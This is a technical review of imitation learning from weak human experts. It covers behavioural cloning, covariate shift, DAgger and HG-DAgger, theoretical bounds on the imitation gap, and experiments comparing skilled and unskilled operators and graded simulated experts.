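# Learning from a weak human expert: why imitation inherits its faults, and whether interventions can compensate

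## What do imitation and intervention methods do, and what makes an expert weak?

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train an agent to copy someone who can already do the task. An engineer who wants a robot to fold a shirt usually cannot write a formula for folding well, but can record a person doing it and fit a program to the recording. Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer a vehicle this way in the 1980s, and imitation is now one of the main ways to train robot arms. In some versions, the person also watches the agent practise and takes over when it goes wrong.

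The literature uses "expert" for the person an agent learns from, regardless of that person's skill. Experts are often not especially good at the task, and an agent that copies them tends to end up no better.

### Basic terms

The terms are easiest to define with an example. In *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a seven-jointed robot arm has to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. Two cameras near the gripper supply images. The arm receives ten commands a second, and each attempt lasts at most 50 commands, or five seconds. A person supervises with a 3D mouse, which can move the gripper in space. The person takes control of the arm by touching the mouse and gives it back by letting go.

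The *state* is everything about the present moment that affects what happens next: the joint angles, the peg's position and tilt, and where it touches the board. The arm gets only camera images and its own joint readings, which are a partial *observation* of the state. An *action* is one command. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *horizon* is the number of steps in an attempt, here 50.

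To say how good a policy is, one needs a *reward*, a number attached to each step. For the peg it could be 1 at the step when the peg goes in and 0 at all others. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an attempt, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The *value function* gives the return to expect from a state under a given policy:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in s and following π.

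Q^π(s, a) is the same expectation when the first action is a and π chooses all the later ones. With the peg reward above and no discounting, V is the probability that the policy gets the peg in from state s. A peg aligned above the hole might have a value of 0.9, while one jammed at an angle against the rim might have a value of 0.2. In the jammed state, lifting has a higher Q than pressing harder.

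In pure imitation, the learner never sees the reward and has only the expert to learn from. Outside evaluators use the reward to measure the result.

### Behavioural cloning and covariate shift

The simplest method is behavioural cloning. A person steers the arm through the task several times while a computer records the observation s and the command a at every step. Supervised learning then adjusts the policy π to make the recorded commands as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log π(a|s) over the recordings. For the peg task, Luo and colleagues used five suboptimal recordings.

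The loss in this procedure measures only disagreement with the person, so a wrong command gets the same penalty whether it is harmless or jams the peg. Clumsy recordings count as much as good ones unless somebody removes them. The recordings also cover only the states that the person reached.

That last omission causes the best-known failure of cloning. Suppose the clone's command at step 12 leaves the peg two millimetres further left than the person ever had it. The camera image is now unlike anything in the recordings, so the next command is partly a guess, and a poor guess moves the peg further out. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025), a set of university lecture notes, describes the same problem for a car. All the training data come from the middle of the lane, so the policy has no examples of what to do at the edge. The textbook *Principles of Robot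 Autonomy* (2026) defines this mismatch between the data met in training and the data met in deployment as *covariate shift*. The errors compound, in the worst case with the square of the horizon, so a clone with a low error on the recordings may still fail to insert the peg.

Covariate shift can occur however good the expert is. A flawless expert may make it worse, because demonstrations in which a peg never jams don't show how to free it.

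### DAgger and HG-DAgger

The remedy is to collect data where the learner goes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner clones the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task with its current policy and reaches whatever states it reaches.
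3. For each of those states, the expert gives the action that they would have taken.
4. The new labels join all the earlier ones, the learner retrains on the whole set, and the procedure returns to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation. In a common variant, the expert's action replaces the learner's on a fraction of the steps. This fraction starts large and shrinks each round, so that poor early policies do not fill the dataset with irrelevant states. DAgger pairs the learner's states with the expert's actions and discards the learner's actions and their results.

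Step 3 is easy for a computer program and awkward for a person. The supervisor would have to watch the peg scrape along the board and supply, ten times a second, the push that she would have given, while the arm does something else. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people steer by feedback. If their commands have no effect, or an effect only now and then, the controls seem to lag, and people start to overcorrect. The labels get worse for reasons that have nothing to do with how well the person can do the task. Kelly and colleagues therefore let the human decide who is in control (HG stands for "human-gated"):

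1. The learner starts from a cloned policy and performs the task while the human watches.
2. When the human judges that the learner has entered an unsafe state, the human takes over.
3. The human steers back to a safe state, without interruption, and returns control.
4. The computer adds to the dataset only the actions that the human took while in control. The learner retrains on everything collected so far, and the next round begins.

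Two of these events need separate names. The *intervention* is the human's taking control, and the *correction* is what the human does with it.

Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a driving task, weaving between parked cars on a two-lane road. All three started with a policy cloned from 10,000 labels, then went through five rounds of about 2,000 labels each. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two, as measured by how often the car collided or left the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the learner controlled the car more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived lag made the labels worse, but they did not test this separately.

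HG-DAgger is still in everyday use. Operators of *DeMaVLA* (2026), a clothes-folding robot, take over when its policy enters an unsafe, unstable or clearly suboptimal state, and guide it back to a valid one. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a model for desktop manipulation, keeps only the corrections from episodes that ended in success. This adds a check on task success that the original procedure lacks.

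HG-DAgger does not train the policy on the learner's own steps, including those that made the supervisor take over. Policy training also ignores the fact that she took over, and the long stretches in which she watched and saw no reason to step in. Kelly and colleagues did log how uncertain the learner was at each takeover, and they used the average of the last quarter of those entries as a threshold for predicting risk.

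### What makes an expert weak

An expert is *suboptimal* if some other policy earns a higher expected return. The expert's *suboptimality gap* is the difference between the best possible expected return and the expert's own. By this definition, nearly everyone who controls a robot with a 3D mouse is suboptimal. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. They found that the people's corrections were worse than both the actions of a well-trained reference policy and human demonstrations.

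Experiments need experts of known weakness, so researchers mostly use programs and grade them. The grades come from a convention in *D4RL* (2020), a collection of benchmark tasks and datasets:

normalised score = 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score).

Luo and colleagues use "a 40% expert" to mean roughly one that scores 40 on a scale where acting at random scores 0 and a reference expert for the task scores 100. If random actions bring a return of 100 and the reference expert gets 5,100, a policy with a return of 2,100 scores 40. The simulated walking and hopping tasks use this normalised return. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, they measure performance by success rate, so a 40% expert succeeds in about four attempts out of ten. Some of their experts score 110, because the reference is a particular trained policy and not a proven optimum.

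A success rate measures how far an expert falls short but doesn't describe the expert's mistakes. Two people who each insert the peg in four out of ten attempts may fail in different ways, so learners that copy them will inherit different faults.

The mildest weakness is the random slip. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih et al., 2022) models a demonstrator who follows the optimal policy with probability ρ and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all the actions. If ρ = 0.6 and one of five possible actions is right, the demonstrator takes the right action with probability 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 and each wrong one with probability 0.08. A clone that reproduces these probabilities slips as often as the demonstrator. With enough data, however, the noise averages out, and a clone that always takes the most likely action never slips.

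More demonstrations do not correct a systematic mistake. Suppose the supervisor views the scene from one side and always brings the peg in with a slight tilt. Every recording then contains the same tilt, and adding more recordings only reinforces it in the cloned policy. Beliaev and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing many demonstrators and estimating what each does well. But if all the demonstrators share the same viewpoint and tilt the peg the same way, the comparison cannot reveal the mistake, and the tilt is taken for skill.

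Other faults come more from the interface than from the person. The introductory text *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) mentions demonstrators who overshoot, hesitate or jerk because the controls are coarse. Some motions are impossible to demonstrate this way. According to *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025), a person cannot do a multi-turn unscrewing through an ordinary remote-control interface, though it is easy by hand. Delay is a large part of the problem. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) asked operators to move a simulated gripper to a target 2 cm across. The operators took about 13 seconds on average with no added delay, 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds of delay, and 62 seconds with 800 milliseconds.

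The same team measured how much of this clumsiness a clone picks up. They trained four policies to move a block with two arms, each on 100 demonstrations, of which 0, 20, 50 or 80 per cent were full of pauses and detours. From the cleanest set to the dirtiest, the wrist's path grew by 21.5 cm in the demonstrations and by 19.4 cm in the trained policies. The policies therefore reproduced about 90 per cent of the extra path length, but only about 45 per cent of the extra jerkiness. This is one task and one type of model, but the pattern is what we would expect from the distinction between slips and systematic mistakes. Jerkiness varies between recordings and partly cancels out, while policies learn repeated detours as part of the task.

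An interface can also make a good expert look erratic. In another of the team's experiments, the operator could see a block that lay outside the robot's camera view and reached for it with the nearer arm every time. The data didn't show why the operator chose that arm, and the clone chose the correct one in half of its trials, no better than chance. When operators made the robot lean over and look before choosing, the clone chose correctly in all 30 trials.

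Finally, skill can vary from state to state. Beliaev and colleagues give the example of one demonstrator who is good at washing dishes and another who is good at vacuuming, so they let ρ depend on the state as well as the person. Similarly, someone may carry the peg across the table well but handle the last few millimetres badly. This is a particular problem for interactive methods, which collect the expert's actions where the learner is in trouble, because the states that are hard for the learner may well be hard for the expert too.

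### Acting and judging

A supervisor in HG-DAgger decides when to step in as well as how to act, whereas so far we have treated an expert only as a policy. Teegavarapu and colleagues model the human as a gating function, which gives the probability of stepping in after what the robot has just done, and a policy, which gives the actions that follow. Luo and colleagues build their simulated experts similarly, using one policy to supply the expert's actions and a separate value function, which may belong to a much better policy, to decide whether the learner is doing badly.

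A person could have the second ability without the first. Imagine a supervisor whose hand wavers by more than the 1.5 mm that the hole allows. With the mouse, she gets the peg in four times out of ten. But when she watches the arm, she can see the peg catch on the rim and the gripper keep pushing, and she knows that pushing will not help. In the terms above, her own policy has a value of 0.4 from the start of the task, but she ranks the learner's actions much as an excellent policy's Q would, so the label "a 40% expert" describes only her manual control.

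The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) says that trainers who find a task too difficult to demonstrate typically still know what good behaviour looks like. *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) provides some direct evidence. It uses three tasks at which skilled operators fail by remote control: carrying a plate of small tomatoes, standing a marker upright after passing it from one gripper to the other, and pouring wine. Over ten attempts at each task, the operators' success rates were 0, 10 and 0 per cent, but they could immediately say what had gone wrong, for instance that the plate had tilted too far. When domain experts turned this kind of knowledge into fixed limits on the robot's motion, success rates by remote control rose to 20, 60 and 60 per cent.

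Knowing what failure looks like brought a real gain, though the figures are rough with ten trials per task. The domain experts' knowledge also had gaps. A coding program wrote limits and revised them after studying recordings of the attempts. These limits reached 70, 90 and 90 per cent, partly through constraints the experts had not thought of.

Some judgments are also harder than others. Anyone can see after five seconds that the peg is not in the hole. It takes some experience to see at the third second that the attempt is going wrong, and it may take more insight than the supervisor has to know which command in the first second caused the trouble. Kelly and colleagues also warn that HG-DAgger does not suit domains where the human cannot quickly spot an unsafe situation and react to it. An operator who controls the robot skillfully but notices trouble late would be poor at deciding when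 to take over, which is the opposite weakness to that of the supervisor with the wavering hand.

The methods described so far make little use of the second ability. Behavioural cloning and DAgger train only on the expert's actions. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor's judgement determines which states get a label, but the label is still her mouse movement, which is unsteady over the last few millimetres. Luo and colleagues start from information that HG-DAgger discards, the moment she decides to step in.

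## Why does copying an expert also copy its faults, even with interaction?

The supervisor with the wavering hand gets the peg in four times out of ten. An engineer can use DAgger to collect her labels in every state the arm reaches, but however many rounds he runs, the arm generally won't exceed her success rate. DAgger addresses covariate shift, which is only one of two reasons a learner falls short of the best possible policy.

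### Two gaps

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π over a whole attempt. Write π* for the best possible policy, π_E for the expert and π̂ for the learner. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J(π_E)] + [J(π_E) − J(π̂)].

The first bracket is the expert's suboptimality gap. The other is the *imitation gap*, the amount by which the learner falls short of the expert. (Much of the theory writes π* for the expert, whatever its quality, so a theorem about approaching "π*" may say nothing about the optimum.)

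In Ross and colleagues' formulation, behavioural cloning and DAgger both minimise the average of a loss ℓ(s, π), which penalises the policy π for disagreeing with the expert's action in state s. Behavioural cloning averages this loss over the states that the expert visits, and DAgger averages it over the states that π itself visits. Neither average includes the reward or the optimal policy.

If training brings the loss to zero, the learner acts as the expert does in every state it meets. The imitation gap is then zero, but the expert's suboptimality gap is unchanged. The objective can even penalize improvement, since it raises the loss of a policy that holds the peg straight wherever the expert would have tilted it.

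*Dual Policy Iteration* (2018) makes the same point about systems that repeatedly compute a better expert and then train a policy to imitate it. If DAgger trains the policy, a learner with no prediction error improves on the old policy only as much as the new expert does.

Luo and colleagues put both gaps into a single bound for DAgger:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − J(π_E)] + δε/(1 − γ).

Here ε is the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert, 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the horizon, and δ is the shortfall in value at which their simulated expert intervenes. They also construct a small example to show that the bound is tight, meaning that no smaller bound holds in general. Particular learners may do better. The imitation gap can even be negative, for instance when a clone does not reproduce the expert's random mistakes, but neither objective is designed to achieve this.

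### How large the imitation gap can get

The classical bounds assume a task of T steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. For cloning, let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ T²ε.

For DAgger, ε is the same probability averaged over the states that the learner visits, and

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ uTε.

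The factor u is the largest drop in return that can result when the learner reaches a state, takes one action the expert would not have taken, and the expert acts from then on. The drop is relative to the expert acting all along. Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger finds a policy satisfying this bound, up to a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* why the expected loss can grow with the square of the number of steps, T. Suppose a learner errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers after its first error. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the learner then loses the T − t + 1 steps that remain. For small ε, the expected loss summed over all t is about εT²/2. It grows with T² because the learner has T chances to err and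 a single error can lose up to T steps.

Ross and colleagues saw this happen in the video game *Super Mario Bros.* Their expert was a near-optimal planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The cloned controller often got stuck right against an obstacle because none of its examples began there, and more demonstrations of the same kind did not help. Because the planner was so good, nearly all of the clone's loss was imitation gap. Under DAgger, the controller also got stuck during training, but the planner labelled those states, and in later rounds the controller learned to get free.

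In the proof of DAgger's bound, u replaces one factor of T. The proof starts with an attempt in which the expert makes every decision. The learner then takes over the first decision, then the first two, and so on until it makes all T. Each change affects one decision and leaves the expert to finish, so it increases the expected loss by at most u times the probability that the learner and expert disagree at that step. Summing over the T steps gives uTε.

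Because the expert finishes the attempt, u depends on how well the expert recovers from a mistake. If the expert gets back to its usual states within a few steps, u is a small constant. But if the expert cannot free a jammed peg, one command that jams it loses all the reward the attempt would still have earned. In the worst case u grows in proportion to T, and DAgger's bound is then no better than cloning's. So an expert who recovers badly can widen the imitation gap as well as having a gap of its own. Some tasks are also unforgiving whoever is in control, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *How to Guide Your Learner*, and u cannot be small where a single wrong action is ruinous.

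Now some numbers. A task lasts 100 steps, the best policy earns 100 and the expert earns 60. Let ε = 0.01 and u = 2. Cloning's bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is more than the expert earns, so it guarantees nothing. DAgger's bound is 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2, which guarantees a return of about 58. Better training lowers ε, with these results:

| Disagreement rate ε | Cloning earns at least | DAgger earns at least | Expert earns | Best policy earns |
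|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 58 | 60 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 59.8 | 60 | 100 |
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100 |

The 40-point gap between the expert and the best policy remains in every row. At ε = 0.01, eliminating DAgger's remaining error would raise its guarantee by 2 points, while replacing the expert with one who earned 70 would raise it by 10.

The table makes DAgger look slightly better than it is by using the same ε for both methods. The learner's states are usually more varied than the expert's, so the same rate of agreement is harder to reach on them. The zero for cloning is also a worst case. If the expert earns 0.6 at every step and the clone earns nothing after its first error, the clone's expected return is about 38.

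### When the square disappears

Later theory complicates both conclusions that most researchers long drew from these bounds, namely that cloning's error grows with the square of the task's length and that interaction prevents this quadratic growth.

Rajaraman and colleagues study tasks with a finite number of states, S. They show that cloning a deterministic expert (one that always takes the same action in the same state at the same step) from N demonstrations has an expected imitation gap of at most about S·T²/N. They also prove that no algorithm can beat this rate in every task, even if it can query the expert during N attempts of its own. In states that none of those attempts reach, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where any action leads, and in some tasks a wrong guess there ruins the rest of the attempt. Interaction therefore helps only under a further assumption,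 such as a small u. Knowing exactly how the environment responds to each action also helps, and for a deterministic expert it reduces the gap's growth with T from T² to at most T^(3/2).

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain cloning can often avoid an imitation gap that grows with the square of the task's length, T. They assume that training minimises the logarithmic loss, −log π(a|s), that the expert's policy is among the candidates the learner can represent, and that the learner uses the same rule at every step. They bound the probability that the clone departs from the expert at least once during an attempt, rather than counting errors per step. For a deterministic expert, the imitation gap is then at most about R·log|Π|/n, where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations.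 If the only reward is 1 for success, the bound does not depend on T. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with T, as DAgger's does.

The two results are compatible because Rajaraman and colleagues allow a separate rule for each time step, so a longer task means more rules to learn from the same demonstrations. Foster and colleagues also find that quadratic dependence on the horizon can return when the expert chooses actions at random and the task gives a reward at every step. But in their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, lengthening the task did not increase the clone's shortfall, measured on a scale independent of the horizon.

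Robot arms are a harder case because their commands are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems that look benign, if both the expert and the learned policy are simple in a technical sense. No training algorithm avoids this unless the learner can interact with the environment. More complex policies can avoid it, as can expert data that spread out around the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two practical remedies: having the policy commit to several commands at a time, and collecting demonstrations that explore. A supervisor with an unsteady hand may supply some of that spread unintentionally, but her unsteadiness also lowers her own return, which is the clone's target.

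The assumption that the learner can represent the expert is also doubtful in robotics. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) traces the imitation gap to three causes: imperfect optimisation, too few demonstrations, and *misspecification*, where no policy available to the learner acts as the expert does. For example, a robot may bring a peg close to the hole but be unable to insert it as a person would, because it lacks the person's sense of touch. More data and computation don't remove this error. Since such a learner must make some mistakes, it has to try things in the environment to find out which ones are serious.

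Liu and colleagues reduce the gap by having the expert take over only where the learner's action would lose more than some threshold p of the expert's expected return. The bound becomes pT + fεT², where f is the fraction of steps at which the loss exceeds p. With p = 0, they assume the expert controls every step, and the bound is the same as cloning's. If errors that lose a lot of return are rare, a slightly higher p can make f very small, and the bound then grows almost linearly with T, without any assumption about u.

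All of this work concerns the imitation gap. Foster and colleagues stress that their expert can be any policy, optimal or not, and their bounds hold whether the expert earns 60 or 100.

### How interaction can leave the learner below its expert

Interaction may collect labels in the states where the expert is weakest, which may barely affect the expert's own return. Suppose a supervisor teaching a robot arm to insert a peg succeeds 60 per cent of the time when nothing jams, but only 10 per cent once the peg has jammed. She hardly ever jams it herself. The learner jams it in 30 per cent of its attempts and otherwise copies her perfectly, so its success rate is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. More labels from jammed states will not raise this figure, because they only teach the learner to copy someone who fails nine times out of ten in those states. An expert who was no better at ordinary insertion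 but could reliably free a jammed peg would bring the learner back to about 60 per cent.

With the takeovers that Kelly and colleagues introduced, people do not have to label actions without controlling the robot. However, according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), long takeovers may carry the robot far from the states the learner reaches by itself, which interaction was supposed to cover.

Takeovers also leave out what the expert would have done before the emergency. Luo and colleagues imagine a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that imitates this learns to brake hard in front of an obstacle, but not to slow down earlier, which is probably what the driver would have done if she had been driving all along. The learner can therefore copy every correction faithfully and still drive worse than she does. Full DAgger is less prone to this problem because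 the expert also labels the seconds before the emergency. HG-DAgger leaves those seconds out of the training set because the learner is driving.

In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of correcting a robot arm earlier. In the usual, reactive setup, an operator watched the arm and took over when an error happened or seemed likely. In the proactive setup, the operator wore a headset that showed the arm's next 1.5 seconds of planned motion in the workspace, and took over before the error occurred. The four tasks were picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot and putting a lemon in a drawer.

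Policies trained on reactive corrections often made recovery motions when nothing had gone wrong. They had learned to back away and try again as part of the task, much as cloned policies learn a demonstrator's habitual detours. Jiang and colleagues counted these motions in successful attempts and found about a tenth as many in policies trained on proactive corrections.

Fewer needless recoveries did not reliably mean more successes. With the HG-DAgger style of training, which clones the corrections, the success rates over 25 trials were:

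| Task | Reactive corrections | Proactive corrections | A mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 56% | 56% | 60% |
| Towel | 48% | 40% | 52% |
| Carrot | 24% | 28% | 36% |
| Lemon | 20% | 36% | 60% |

Most of the differences between reactive and proactive corrections amount to one or two trials. A mixture of the two did best on all four tasks, which suggests that a cloned policy needs some examples of recovery but does worse when they make up most of the data. *RaC* (2025) builds this balance into data collection. In every intervention, the operator first recovers from the error and then continues the current sub-task, after which the episode ends. The quality of each intervention still depends on the operator's ability to do both.

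### When unlimited queries do not help

A learner might try to avoid the expert's faults by learning what the expert's actions are worth instead of copying them. Value-based imitation does this by fitting a value function to the expert's choices and deriving a policy from it, still without seeing any reward. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) develops such a method, OVI, which queries the expert in states that the learner reaches. OVI picks the candidate value function that most favours the expert's actions over the learner's, shifts the learner towards actions with high values, and repeats.

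If the candidates include the expert's true Q, OVI can get arbitrarily close to the expert's return with enough queries, even when the expert is suboptimal. An engineer may not have such candidates, so Viano and colleagues also study a weaker requirement. The candidates meet it if, for example, they include a function that gives the maximum value to every action the expert ever takes in a state and zero to the rest. This substitute works for an optimal expert because every action that expert takes is optimal.

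Their Theorem C.1 proves that it can fail badly when the expert is suboptimal. The construction has a single state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. One action earns 1 and the other earns 0. The expert picks the better action 90 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.9T over T steps.

Because the expert sometimes takes each action, the substitute gives both the same value, T. Some learners compute their action probabilities from the candidate value functions alone, by applying one fixed formula to a weighted sum of them. If the substitute is the only candidate, any such learner gives both actions the same probability and earns 0.5T. Over 100 steps, the best policy earns 100, the expert 90 and the learner 50, so the imitation gap of 40 is four times the expert's own gap of 10.

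Further queries don't help, even though the learner can make as many as it likes. The answers would show ever more precisely that the expert chooses one action nine times as often as another. That information would be useful, but the learner has no way to represent a preference between two actions that the expert sometimes takes.

The theorem applies only to policies computed from value functions in this way, and only under the weaker requirement, so it does not cover behavioural cloning or DAgger. With enough labels in the same task, either method would reproduce the nine-to-one preference and earn about 90, or 100 if it always took the more frequent action. OVI would match the expert if its candidates included the true Q, whose values for the two actions differ by 1 at every step.

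## How much performance is lost as the expert gets worse?

In some experiments, a learner loses about one point of performance for every point its expert loses, as it would if the imitation gap were the same at every level of expert skill. In others the loss is much smaller or much larger, depending on the task, the type of model and how much of the training data comes from the weak expert. Success rate is also an incomplete measure of a demonstrator, because people who complete a task every time can still give demonstrations from which a robot learns almost nothing.

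### A comparison with graded experts

Luo and colleagues tested the imitation methods with simulated experts of known skill on three tasks. In the pen task, a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom turns a pen to a randomly chosen target. In Walker2d, a two-legged robot walks forward, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot hops forward. The pen scores are success rates, and the Walker2d and Hopper scores are normalised returns.

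Luo and colleagues made a strong, a middling and a weak expert for each task by training policies on different amounts of data. They trained some by cloning and others by reinforcement learning, which learns from reward. These experts have the faults of undertrained programs, which may differ from a person's habits. Each task has only one expert at each skill level, so an odd result may reflect that particular expert rather than its skill level.

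DAgger and HG-DAgger first trained on demonstrations from D4RL's expert-level datasets, with 50 attempts for the pen, 50 for Hopper and 10 for Walker2d. They then went through 100 rounds of five new attempts each. In the standard DAgger runs, the expert intervened when its action differed from the learner's by more than a threshold. In a second set of runs, the expert took over at random moments for 12 to 16 steps at a time and controlled about 85 per cent of all steps.

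| Task | Expert | DAgger | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random takeovers | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 78.1 | 73.5 | 74.3 | 54.1 |
| Pen | 40 | 35.7 | 60.0 | 29.3 | 54.1 |
| Pen | 10 | 8.9 | 28.5 | 9.5 | 54.1 |
| Walker2d | 110 | 57.9 | 53.6 | 112.7 | 44.5 |
| Walker2d | 70 | 20.5 | 44.8 | 69.7 | 44.5 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 19.7 | 44.5 |
| Hopper | 110 | 70.6 | 80.3 | 86.9 | 64.8 |
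| Hopper | 40 | 38.7 | 40.7 | 42.7 | 64.8 |
| Hopper | 15 | 19.5 | 25.2 | 24.4 | 64.8 |

On the pen task, DAgger's score falls almost exactly in proportion to the expert's. The learner reaches 87 per cent of the strong expert's score and 89 per cent of each weaker expert's. HG-DAgger loses only 13 points when the expert's score drops by 50, but loses another 31 when the expert's score drops by a further 30. It outperforms both weaker experts, presumably because the starting demonstrations still shape the policy.

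On Hopper, DAgger loses 32 points when the expert's score drops by 70, and another 19 when it drops by a further 25. The loss looks steeper on Walker2d, where the middling expert scores about a third less than the strong one and DAgger's score falls by about two thirds. However, another table in the paper lists what seems to be the same Walker2d expert at 40. If 40 is correct, DAgger's loss is close to proportional here too, though the learner's score of 69.7 with random takeovers fits an expert score of 70 better.

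With random takeovers, HG-DAgger scores within three points of its expert in five of the nine rows, including all three for Walker2d. The expert controls the robot most of the time in these runs, so the training data mostly show the expert's actions, and the learner learns to copy them. The random rule therefore doubles HG-DAgger's score with the strong Walker2d expert but cuts it to a third with the weak pen expert.

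### Weak labels can spoil a good start

With the weakest expert, DAgger and HG-DAgger both end below plain cloning on all three tasks. DAgger scores 8.9 on the pen task, compared with 54.1 for cloning, 12.4 compared with 44.5 on Walker2d, and 19.5 compared with 64.8 on Hopper. Luo and colleagues say little about this because they focus on the comparison with their own method. With the strongest expert, both methods end above cloning on every task, so the extra rounds of training are not harmful in themselves, and the weak labels are the likely cause.

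How informative this comparison is depends on the clone's training data. Luo and colleagues specify that data only for their real-robot tasks, where the clone learned from the same five recordings that the other methods started with. For the simulations, they report one cloning score per task regardless of the intervening expert's skill level, so the clone presumably learned from the starting demonstrations there too. If so, the learner on the pen task could already succeed in about half of its attempts before the weak expert gave its first label, and a hundred rounds of interaction made it worse.

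The simplest explanation is that the weak labels outnumber the good ones. A hundred rounds of five attempts make 500 attempts, ten times the number of starting demonstrations on the pen and Hopper tasks and fifty times the number on Walker2d. The ratio of weak to good labels is lower than this because the expert did not label every step. DAgger pools all the labels, and where the two sources disagree, the learner mostly follows the larger one. Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, for instance by giving the starting demonstrations more weight.

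In most of the table, interaction helps only when the expert is better than the policy the learner already has. The 40 per cent experts on the pen and Hopper tasks are worse than the clones, and DAgger ends below the clone on both tasks. But the middling Walker2d expert beats the clone, or nearly does, at either of its two listed grades, and DAgger still ends at 20.5. An engineer could avoid the damage by measuring task success after each round and keeping the original clone if it did better, but imitation does not supply a measure of success.

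Something similar happened on a real robot. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained HG-DAgger to hang a Chinese knot, a soft cord ornament, on a small hook, a task that human operators find awkward and often do slowly. HG-DAgger started well with 20 demonstrations, but its success rate later dropped to 40 per cent. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the growing number of poor corrections in the data.

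### Skilled and unskilled operators

Zhao and colleagues also compared a skilled and an unskilled operator on a task in which a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block into place. The skilled operator averaged 99 steps per successful episode and the unskilled one averaged 125. (Training episodes ended after 120 steps, so the operators' own episodes presumably ran without that limit.) Each operator trained one policy with HG-DAgger and one with SiLRI, the team's method, which also learns from a reward for success.

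After an hour, HG-DAgger's success rate averaged 63 per cent across the two operators, with a lower confidence bound of about 40 per cent. SiLRI stayed at around 74 per cent over the last ten minutes. This suggests that HG-DAgger is more sensitive to who corrects it, but the evidence is weak. Each operator did only one run with each method, so the effect of skill can't be separated from ordinary variation between runs, and each point on the curves averages only ten episodes per run.

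*I3L* (2026) has a slightly larger comparison, in which three operators of differing experience corrected a robot as it learned to hang a mug. Over three rounds, the cumulative share of steps under human control fell for all three, but by very different amounts: from 35 to 20 per cent for one, from 16 to 12 for another and from 16 to 15 for the third. This share is a poor substitute for a success rate, because it also falls if an operator becomes more tolerant of the robot's mistakes.

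The best-known data on operator skill come from plain cloning. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, had six people control a simulated robot remotely: two experienced operators, two adequate ones and two beginners. Each pair supplied 100 demonstrations per task. One task was to move a drinks can to a bin, and the other, which needs more precision, was to fit a square nut onto a rod. The team trained a standard clone, which sees only the present moment, and a clone with a memory of recent observations. Their success rates were:

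| Operators | Can, standard clone | Can, with memory | Nut, standard clone | Nut, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 83% | 99% | 59% | 66% |
| Adequate | 72% | 95% | 27% | 45% |
| Beginners | 57% | 92% | 22% | 39% |

Giving the clone memory nearly removes the effect of operator skill on the can task, but not on the nut task. On the can task, the standard clone loses a similar amount at each step down in skill. On the nut task, it loses more than half its success rate between the experienced and adequate operators, but only five more points at the next step. Precise work may require more skill than even the adequate operators have, but each group had two people, so individual habits could also explain the difference.

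Mandlekar and colleagues also tested more directly whether weak data spoil good data, by adding the beginners' 100 demonstrations to the experienced operators' 100. The standard clone got worse, falling from 83 to 76 per cent on the can and from 59 to 47 per cent on the nut. The clone with memory improved slightly on the can and rose from 66 to 73 per cent on the nut. Poor demonstrations can therefore help a model that can handle their variety, at least when they do not outnumber the good ones.

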